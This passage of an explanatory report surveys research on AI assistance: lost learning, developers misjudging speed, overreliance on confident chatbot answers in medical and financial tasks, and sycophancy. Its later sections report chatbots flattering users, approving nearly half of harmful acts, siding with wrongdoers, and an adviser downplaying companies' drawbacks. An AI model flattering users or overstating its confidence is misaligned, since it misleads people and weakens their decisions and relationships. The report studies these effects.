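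In an experiment with Chinese secondary students, which Contractor and Reyes summarise, Strömberg and colleagues found that AI lowered exam scores mostly among the students who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as classmates without it scored the same as those classmates.

### Whether people liked the help

The studies described so far show when unaided performance falls, but most can't show whether people were satisfied in the meantime. Liu and colleagues report how people used GPT-5 but not how they rated it. Rismanchian and colleagues had only the platform's records of times and answers. The fact that 61 percent of people with GPT-5 mainly wanted answers doesn't establish that they approved of it, because people paid a flat fee may ask for an answer to finish sooner.

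Contractor and Reyes did ask students how much they enjoyed the session, on a scale from 0 to 10. Students without AI gave it 5.2, and access to ChatGPT raised that by about 0.6, a difference that again falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among those who used ChatGPT, 88 percent called it somewhat or very helpful. In this experiment, students with access to ChatGPT probably both enjoyed the session more and learned more.

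Right after studying, students with ChatGPT rated their knowledge no higher than the control group did, although they scored higher on the test. So they had learned more without noticing, the reverse of the Turkish students with GPT Tutor. A week later, after the second test, students estimated how much AI had changed their scores, or would have changed them. The control group guessed a gain of about 25 points. Students who had been allowed ChatGPT guessed 3 points on average, close to the measured 4. Using the tool and then taking an exam without it seems to have made their estimates more realistic.

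The clearest case of people preferring the less useful help comes from English schools. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) studied 405 students aged 14 and 15 from seven schools and analysed the results of 344. Each student spent 10 to 15 minutes on each of two short history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis. All studied one passage with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. For the other, some only took notes, and the rest used the chatbot and took notes. The researchers told the chatbot to define words, explain ideas and summarise, and told the students how to use it for active reading.

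Immediately after each passage, students rated the activity for enjoyment and helpfulness, among other things. At the end of the session they chose which activity they preferred. Three days later they took a surprise test on both passages.

Students remembered and understood passages better when they took notes, with or without the chatbot, than when they used the chatbot alone. Yet most students preferred the chatbot to note-taking and thought it had been more helpful.

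The difference may not be large. Contractor and Reyes calculate that requiring notes alongside the chatbot had an effect of only 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment also had no group that only read the passage, so using the chatbot may still have been better than reading alone. Many students said they liked the chatbot because it made difficult text easier to follow, and valued notes because they helped them remember. A student can prefer the first benefit to the second without making a mistake, especially when not expecting a test. Their judgement that the chatbot was more helpful is harder to defend if "helpful" meant helping them learn the passage, as the researchers had asked them to do.

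*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes another experiment, in which Fan and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT to some of 117 people while they wrote essays. The essays written with ChatGPT improved, but the researchers detected no difference in what people learned or in their motivation for the task itself.

### When the AI will still be there

All these tests take the AI away, and a person might reasonably ask why the results matter. People who will always have an assistant in their pocket don't need to multiply fractions without one, just as they don't need to find a street without a map. On this view, the results that matter are those with GPT-5 switched on, when people solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group, and the loss appears only in a situation that the researchers created.

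People who get worse at long division by hand because they use a calculator are not clearly worse off. Whether losing a skill matters depends on what else the person needs it for.

Liu and colleagues answer that other skills depend on fractions and reading. A student who never properly understands fractions will struggle with algebra, where there may be no single question to hand to an AI. This is plausible, and it matters much more for children than for the adults in their experiments, who had presumably learned fractions years before. But none of their experiments followed anyone into algebra, so the argument rests on what is known about learning mathematics in general. A study of patent lawyers that Contractor and Reyes mention is loosely consistent with the argument. In it, Autor and colleagues (2026) found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers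 but not of junior ones, as one would expect if people need some skill before they can learn from watching a machine do the job.

The other reply is that someone has to notice when the AI is wrong. This is a good reason to keep a skill, but people who have the skill won't necessarily use it. The Turkish students knew enough arithmetic to catch GPT Base's mistakes, but they copied many of them. As assistants make fewer mistakes, checking will catch fewer errors and feel more like a waste of time, although the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

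Checking matters most when errors are serious and hard to notice. Code that misuses an unfamiliar library may run for months before it fails, and a reviewer has to know how the library is supposed to work to catch the mistake. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who learned a library with AI knew less about it than those who learned it without AI, so they would be less prepared to review code that the same AI wrote for them.

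## Programmers who felt faster than they were

In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, experienced programmers misjudged whether AI was speeding up their work. Speed ought to be easier to judge than learning, since nobody has to wait months for the result. Shen and Tamkin needed a test to show how much less their developers had learned with AI.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

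For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR, which ran the study, paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real jobs their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then assigned each job at random, with equal odds, to be done with AI allowed or forbidden. When AI was allowed, developers could choose their own tools or use none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was forbidden, they could still use a search engine. They completed 136 jobs with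 AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, and the jobs took two hours on average.

Listing the jobs first matters because AI can make programmers look more productive than they are. They may write longer code that does the same thing, or split one change into several. This would raise a count of lines or contributions without reducing the time needed to finish a job chosen in advance.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. After the study, they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. Jobs actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent longer. A job that would take two hours without AI would therefore take about two hours and 23 minutes with it, though the developers would have believed it took about an hour and 36 minutes. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving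 of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

The 19 percent is an adjusted figure. The raw averages differ by 34 percent, but the jobs assigned to the AI group were slightly harder by the developers' forecasts, and the researchers corrected for that.

The developers logged their own time on each job, and other ways of measuring time showed a similar slowdown. They were fairly good at predicting which jobs would be long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they misjudged how AI help affected their speed. Like the student with an AI tutor, they couldn't see how the same work would have gone without it.

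### Why the AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing clear either way on the other ten.

- The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and they slowed down more on the kinds of work they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated, and developers reported that AI did worse in such code.
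- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code.
- It lacked the unwritten knowledge that regular contributors share about how a project works.
- Developers expected too much of AI. They were free to ignore it whenever it didn't help, but they believed that it did.

In screen recordings of 74 jobs, developers who were allowed to use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for replies, checking them and doing nothing visible on the screen. The researchers found little support for several objections, including cheating, an unfamiliar editor and outdated models. They also warn that 16 people are too few to give much confidence in any single explanation.

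The developers may have given up some speed for ease, though the study could not settle this. Some reported that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor. A programmer who finishes later but less tired may have made a reasonable choice, and would have good reason to give the AI a thumbs-up. But the question at the end of the study was about time, so the answers measure perceived benefit, not satisfaction.

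### Whether AI still slows developers down

The slowdown was found with tools that are now old. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original 16, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust that method to measure the effect of AI.

The results point towards a gain, though neither estimate is clearly different from zero. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time tasks took by 18 percent for the ten returning developers, with a margin of error from 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate is a 4 percent cut, with a margin from 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer.

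Both estimates are also probably too low, because many developers who like AI refused to work without it. Some declined to join a study that would make them do half their work unaided. Among those who did join, between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and those are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A developer invited back from the first study wanted to help the research but was torn because "I really like using AI!"

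Other problems had less obvious effects. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven some people away. Developers also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they now worked on one while an AI agent worked on another.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it can't tell from its data how much more. The first trial covered only people working on large projects they knew very well, and Becker and colleagues said at the time that AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The 19 percent figure also comes from two versions of Claude that have since been superseded, so it doesn't measure the effect of current tools.

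### Whether developers can tell

Programmers could still be poor judges of what AI does to their speed even if it now makes them faster. If the returning developers really do save 18 percent, their estimate of 20 percent, which was badly wrong in 2025, would now be almost exactly right. But the estimate could have become accurate because the tools improved, without the developers getting any better at judging.

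In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) says the 2025 trial is the only study it knows of that has compared what people say about their speed with an experiment on the same people. The second trial can't provide a reliable comparison because its measured times are unreliable.

METR's early 2026 survey of 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and founders offers some indirect evidence. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, which would mean finishing in a third of the time, a far larger saving than either trial found. The survey can't be compared directly with the trials, because the people and tasks were different and only about 2 percent of those METR emailed replied. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about the value of their work. It could see the public output of two of them, and concluded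 that both were overstating their gains.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They may have been better calibrated because they knew about the 2025 result, or they may have over-corrected for it. METR weakly favours the first explanation.

### Chatbots on tasks that take a minute

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, looked for the same mistake in ordinary people doing tasks that take less than five minutes. Their three experiments, with 2,691 people in the United States, used 24 such tasks, including adding 27 and 56, naming five Olympic medallists and writing a thank-you note. The assistant was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

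In the main experiment, one group of 600 people read the tasks and predicted how long they would take. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with the chatbot, and a hidden timer recorded how long they took.

| Average time per task | Alone | With the chatbot | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

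People predicted their speed without AI well but were off by a factor of two about their speed with it. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. On the easier version of each task, the chatbot made people about ten seconds slower, mostly because of the time spent writing the prompt, which took longer than reading the reply. Some of that delay comes from the study's design, which required people in the chatbot group to send at least one prompt even if they already knew the answer.

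The chatbot did make the tasks feel easier. People who used it rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, against 2.36 for those who worked alone. They had expected it to reduce effort, but by more than it did. Yu and colleagues point out that how pleasant and demanding a task is affects how long it seems to take. People may therefore mistake easier work for faster work. This could also explain why the METR developers felt faster than they were, though neither team tested it.

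People also used the chatbot more than expected. Those given the option used it on 47 percent of tasks, while a separate group shown the same tasks said they would prefer to use it on only 33 percent. On the easier versions the figures were 38 and 20 percent. Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. This goes further than their evidence, because the second group stated only a preference and nobody was asked how often they had used the chatbot. Someone may sincerely prefer to do sums in their head and still use a chatbot when one is available.

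Most of these judgements were forecasts by people who had not done the tasks, so they are more like the METR developers' forecast of 24 percent than their later estimate of 20 percent. The third experiment, with 592 people, is more informative about whether experience helps. The researchers had some people do two tasks with the chatbot and others do two alone, then gave everyone two easy tasks and let them choose whether to use it. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5 percent of the later tasks, against 27.7 percent for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although it usually was on such tasks.

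That sequence took only minutes, and part of the effect may be inertia. Still, the result suggests that a little practice with a chatbot doesn't teach people how much time it saves.

### Four days without a chatbot

People can also make the opposite mistake. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days. The participants, who included students, a junior developer, an English teacher and a DJ, kept diaries of the moments when they wanted to use one, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

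The participants often underestimated how long their tasks would take. One gave up looking for information on some equipment because it took too long to be worthwhile, and another became nervous and changed her schedule or worked overtime. Oh and colleagues take this as a sign that people had not fully realized how much the models were speeding them up.

This is much weaker evidence than either of the other studies. Only ten people took part, the researchers did not time any tasks, and people may misjudge how long tasks take with a chatbot too. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for two years may also be slower without it than if they had never used it, because they are out of practice at searching or never learned the task. The junior developer described himself as unable to catch a bug. The four days therefore show how much these people now depend on the models rather than how much time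 the models had saved them.

The two errors may still have a common source if people estimate times well for the way they usually work and guess for the other way. Yu and colleagues' participants knew how long a small task takes unaided and misjudged the time with AI, while the Korean participants had grown used to AI and misjudged the time without it. This explanation is speculative, but it would explain why the error changes direction.

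### What an estimate of speed is worth

If the error in self-reports does change direction, nobody can correct it by subtracting a fixed amount. The gap of about 40 percentage points in METR's 2025 trial applies to the developers and tools it studied, and taking 40 points off everyone's estimate would be no better founded than believing the estimate.

Even an accurate estimate of speed may be a poor measure of how much more a person achieves. METR's survey gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, but who might sensibly have skipped it without AI. The median answer was three times when METR asked about speed, and between 1.4 and 2 times when it asked about the value of people's work.

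Time that one person saves can also be lost later in the process. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of more than 700 companies. After the companies introduced AI agents that write code, the amount of code rose by 30 percent, but the number of completed tasks did not change significantly. The average wait for reviewers to approve and merge new code rose from about seven days to ten and a half, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. A programmer at one of these companies could be right that she writes code faster, even if her product ships no sooner.

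The same gap appears at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Staff using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to a November 2026 METR assessment described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things, so both could be true. But METR treated the staff figures as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had put little effort into answering informal polls and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company.

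Self-reports are still useful. METR relied on conversations with its participants when it concluded that AI was probably helping them more in 2026 than in 2025, and a change in what many people report is harder to dismiss than any one person's figure. Self-reports are also good evidence that people value the tools. The median person in METR's survey said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers that figure a weak measure of productivity, and it may reflect easier work as much as faster work.

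A developer who wants to know her own speed could copy the trial by listing her jobs, flipping a coin to decide whether to use AI on each, and logging the time. She would need many jobs to get a clear result, since METR's developers completed about 15 each and even all 246 together left a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent. She would also have to do about half of them without AI, which many developers now won't do for $50 an hour.

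## Confident advice that was wrong

A programmer can time her work to check whether AI makes her faster, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a headache needs a doctor, or whether a share suits a cautious saver, has little besides the reply to judge the advice by.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets, and it answers clearly and confidently that he can. In people, a fluent and confident answer is a fair sign of knowledge, because those who don't know a subject tend to hesitate. It is a much weaker sign in a language model, which writes fluently whether or not the content is right, but the man has nothing else to judge by. He doesn't know that ibuprofen can interfere with his tablets, so he gives the answer a thumbs-up for being quick and clear. If his blood pressure later rises, he might never connect it with the advice.

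This is overreliance, since he would have done better to call a pharmacist. People also tend to trust a reply that agrees with what they already think, but a confident tone can persuade someone who has no opinion.

### Sounding sure and being right

An adviser is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence should be correct.

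Suppose an assistant sounds 90 percent sure of every answer but is right 60 percent of the time, a calibration error of 30 percentage points. Over 100 questions, a reader who believes the tone expects 10 wrong answers and gets 40. Suppose also that he can check any answer with a phone call that costs £10 of his time and always settles the matter, while acting on a wrong answer costs £50. If one answer in ten were wrong, acting without checking would cost him £5 per answer on average, so skipping the call would be sensible. With four in ten wrong, it costs him £20. If he skips the calls because he believes the lower error rate, he loses £2,000 over 100 questions, when checking every answer would have cost £1,000.

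An assistant that is right 60 percent of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it opened every answer with "I am 60 percent sure", and the user would check everything. An assistant that sounded sure when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong would help the user more, because only the doubtful answers would need checking. Researchers call this quality discrimination.

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, and the probability of the option it picks tracks fairly well how often it is right. Readers see the text of the answer but not this probability. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence with readers' confidence in experiments with 301 people in the United States. Each person read a model's answers, usually with explanations, to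 40 exam-style multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

The researchers measured calibration by sorting people's estimates into bands, comparing the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right, and averaging the gaps. For people who judged GPT-3.5's answers, the average gap was about 29 points, mainly because of overconfidence. People who thought they knew the topic well did no better than people who didn't.

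Part of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent right, so someone who assumed a chatbot would do about as well as usual would have looked overconfident.

The results for discrimination are harder to explain away, because they depend on how people ranked the answers and not on how high their estimates were. GPT-3.5's hidden confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 75 percent of the time. For people who read its explanations, the figure was 59 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. The results for the other two models were similar.

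In a second round with 179 of the 301 people, the researchers varied the confidence and length of the explanations. Some began "I am sure", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, the long version typically had 115 words and the short one 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and the level of confidence. People trusted longer explanations more, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long version than with the shortest (they scored 0.54 against 0.57, a difference that could easily be chance).

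The opening words of an answer had an even stronger effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 percent of the time, and on answers beginning "I am certain it's" 96 percent of the time. The neutral "I would answer it's" got 68 percent, the same as "I'm fairly sure it's". The figures are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so only the large differences mean much. Still, people clearly do take doubt into account when an answer expresses it.

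Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why models sound too confident. Raters may prefer longer, more detailed explanations, so that training on their choices produces replies that are too convincing. Or a model that has given an answer may then write whatever text best fits it, much as people talk up an option after choosing it. The experiments tested neither guess. Participants weren't asked whether they liked the explanations, and they faced no consequences for trusting a wrong one.

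### Medical answers that read as well as a doctor's

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked about satisfaction in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 real patient questions and doctors' replies from the online health service HealthTap, and had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56 percent as high accuracy and 44 percent as low. They then put together a set of 90 answers, with 30 from doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones.

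In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten of these answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' on every measure, though these differences could be chance. Readers rated the accurate AI answers above the inaccurate ones, so their ratings partly reflected quality. But for trust and satisfaction, that gap was only about as large as the one between the inaccurate answers and the doctors'.

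In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The finding is a little weaker than the paper's title. Answers labeled "low accuracy" were not always wrong. Each physician could say that an answer was accurate, might be, or was not, and an answer with three "maybes" and a "yes" counted as low. The doctors' replies were also fairly easy to beat, since some were hurried and full of typing errors, and readers found them harder to understand. When six other physicians graded all the answers without knowing the source, they rated GPT-3's about as accurate as the doctors'. Members of the public did the same, which was reasonable on average, but they were mistaken to be nearly as pleased with the bad answers as with the good ones.

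GPT-3 did not always sound sure of itself. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. If the doctor is right, this reply is misleading despite its cautious tone, because the doubt is about whether the surgery would succeed rather than whether it is the right treatment.

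Participants in these experiments imagined being the patient. Their ratings of trust and satisfaction were real reactions to the text, but they could only guess whether they would follow the advice. The study did not measure actual decisions or effects on health.

### A financial adviser people wanted to use again

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, measured both how well people decided and what they thought of the help. People recruited at a university each played an invented investor, such as a cautious saver who wants regular dividends. They told an AI adviser what they were looking for, discussed four companies with it one at a time, and ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in them. A financial expert had already scored how well each company suited each investor, so better advice should bring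 a person's ranking closer to the expert's. The researchers measured the match with a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Swapping two neighbouring companies in a perfect ranking of four lowers it to 0.8.

In one of the two experiments, 31 people tried two versions of the adviser, both built on Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model. One version's prompt described an extroverted and agreeable personality, and the other's described a conscientious one.

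| | Extroverted | Conscientious | Could the gap be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 | Not tested |
| Willing to use the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 4.89 | Unlikely |
| Overall satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.58 | 5.27 | Yes |
| Emotional trust (1 to 7) | 5.15 | 5.04 | Yes |

People were more willing to use the adviser that had helped them less. According to the paper's abstract, they were also more satisfied with it and trusted it more. Their satisfaction scores were higher for that adviser, but the gap is too small to rule out chance. The gap in emotional trust, meaning how content people felt to rely on the adviser, is clear only among those whose wishes both advisers had recorded correctly. The gap in decision quality is also less certain than it looks, because the paper reports no test of it and both correlations are low.

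The other experiment, with 29 people, compared an adviser that had the investor's stated wishes in its prompt with one that didn't. People's rankings of the companies had a correlation of 0.31 with the correct order when they used the personalised adviser, against 0.11 with the other. The correlation was 0.48 when the personalised adviser had recorded their wishes correctly. People noticed little of this difference, and agreed about equally for both advisers that "the advisor understands my needs" (5.72 and 5.76 out of 7). When the personalised adviser had misunderstood the investor, the correlation fell to −0.23, so people's rankings leaned towards the wrong order.

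Nobody invested any money or checked how the shares did afterwards. A decision counted as "good" if one expert judged that it fit an invented person's wishes. Real investors would know their own wishes better, and might challenge the advice more with their own savings at stake.

### The Oxford trial

The largest of these studies is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial led from Oxford with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each person read up to two of ten medical scenarios written by three doctors and imagined having the symptoms at home. They then chose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each used a different chatbot, built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they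 normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases on average and chose the right action in 56 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent.

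The chatbot groups did about as well as the control group at choosing what to do, but worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a little under half of that group naming one. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were.

Misplaced trust explains only some of this. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details that a doctor would have asked about. Across all the conversations, people also failed to pick out the right suggestions. A chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions on average, and 34 percent of them were correct. People then listed 1.33 on average, and 39 percent of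 those were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's list at random. Steyvers and colleagues found the same weakness with quiz questions.

A few people explained their choices. One wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld some symptoms and later used them to test the chatbot's suggestions, a check most people wouldn't think of. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. A chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room, while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. Neither could have known that the advice depended so much on small differences in wording.

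Bean and colleagues asked people how much they trusted language models, in general and for medical questions, and how likely they were to recommend them to family and friends. These questions measured attitudes to the technology rather than satisfaction with the conversation people had just had, so the trial provides evidence about the quality of their decisions but little about whether they liked help that failed them. The participants were not ill, and the researchers observed no real outcomes.

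The models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge, but Bean and colleagues doubt that this alone would help. The models they tested could already name the condition, and scores on medical exam questions poorly predicted how well people did with the chatbots. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, so a developer who tested only on simulated patients would have greatly overestimated how well real people do.

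### Telling people when the answer is doubtful

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to express uncertainty when its confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues tested this on their existing data by keeping only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's hidden confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

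Their own answers did not improve. People had agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39 percent of the time. They could rely only on their own knowledge, which was worse than the model's. A warning is more useful to the man with the blood-pressure tablets, because he can ring someone who knows.

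The form of the warning matters too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing a model's doubt in a large experiment. Marking doubt on individual words made people agree with the AI more but no better at spotting its errors. Marking it on the relations stated in the answer, or giving one figure for the whole answer, made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking relations also led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

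*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, notes that access to sources may help people spot incorrect answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support behind them is weak.

Another approach is to make the reader stop and think. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) describes an experiment with 342 Chinese undergraduates and a much newer model, GPT-5.4. The students answered 24 questions on reasoning, data and the credibility of claims. One group worked alone, one could consult ChatGPT, and one consulted ChatGPT and answered three short questions before deciding, including what would make them reject its recommendation. ChatGPT was wrong about a third of the time. In those cases, students who only consulted it ended up with its wrong answer 62 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for students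 who also answered the three questions. Consulting ChatGPT also left students more confident in their final answers, at 76 out of 100 against 68 for those who worked alone.

These figures need caution because they are inconsistent. In the group that simply consulted ChatGPT, students' final answers matched its recommendation on 59 percent of tasks. If their answers matched 62 percent of its wrong recommendations, they could have matched only about 57 percent of its right ones. Even if students were correct every time they rejected a wrong recommendation, they would have got at most about 51 percent of the tasks right, but Ren reports 72 percent. The 62 percent also includes cases where students had picked the same wrong answer before they opened ChatGPT, so it overstates how often the advice misled students.

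The financial advisers offer the closest evidence in these studies on whether people like an assistant less when it admits doubt. Takayanagi and colleagues counted the words each adviser used and found that the conscientious one used more uncertain and negative language, while the extroverted one used more positive language. They also read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser emphasized a company's attractions and passed over serious drawbacks. Seven of the 31 people described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident. People ranked the companies better with the conscientious adviser but were less willing to use it again. The two prompts also differed in warmth and openness, so people may have preferred the extroverted adviser as much for its friendliness as for its confidence.

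## Personal advice: flattery and what people report weeks later

An expert can check whether someone ranked four companies well, and a doctor can say whether a headache needed an ambulance. No one can check a chatbot's answer in the same way when a man asks whether he was wrong to walk out of his sister's wedding. He will probably enjoy being told he was right, whether or not it helps him make peace with her.

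### Measuring flattery when there is no right answer

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or good advice support. When a question has a known answer, researchers can test for sycophancy by stating a false belief, such as that Nice is the capital of France, and seeing whether the model agrees. Personal questions have no known answer to check against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for a model's general affirmation of users, including their actions, views and self-image. A model can affirm users this way even while contradicting them, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

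The researchers measured how often a model approved of what a user had done or planned to do. They counted only replies that explicitly approved or explicitly disapproved, and took the share that approved. They tested 11 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, on three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a professional columnist or from Reddit, the discussion site
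- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them posts where the forum had said yes
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work

The people who replied to the requests for advice approved 39 percent of the time. The paper's summary says that the models approved 49 percent more often than humans. This appears to mean 49 percentage points more, or nearly nine cases out of ten, because the paper's charts show each model's difference from 39 percent. If it were a relative increase, the models would have approved about 58 percent of the time.

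The models sided with the user in 51 percent of the forum disputes and approved of 47 percent of the harmful acts. The human rate for the forum disputes was zero by design, because the researchers had picked posts where the forum blamed the poster. Any disagreement with the forum therefore counts as flattery, whatever caused it.

The method also leaves out most replies to the requests for advice. A typical model clearly took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests. Cheng and colleagues excluded the other replies because human judges couldn't reliably tell quiet approval from neutrality. The researchers report the same pattern when they count the replies in other ways.

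*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) uses readers' ratings of conversations, which avoids the need for a human baseline. In three studies, 877 people read chats between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on a list of statements, which the researchers cut down to eight. These fall into three groups: uncritical agreement (for example, the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint), obsequiousness (it flattered excessively) and excitement (it seemed keen to engage). Chatbots that the researchers had instructed to flatter scored higher on all three.

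### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how flattery affects the person receiving it. In the first two, people imagined being the wrongdoer in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, in all of which GPT-4o had wrongly said the poster was not at fault. Some read GPT-4o's approving reply, and others read a version that agreed with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered questions.

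In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. Hidden instructions required one assistant to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint of the same study).

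Suppose a woman left an old friend out of a weekend away, and the friend is hurt. The approving assistant would tell her that the weekend was hers to plan and that she had good reasons to keep the group small. The disapproving one would say that leaving her friend out without a word was unkind and that she should apologise.

The table shows how far people's answers moved when the assistant approved, compared with when it disapproved. The scales ran from 1 to 7, except for the trust questions, which ran from 0 to 7.

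| | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, named source also varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
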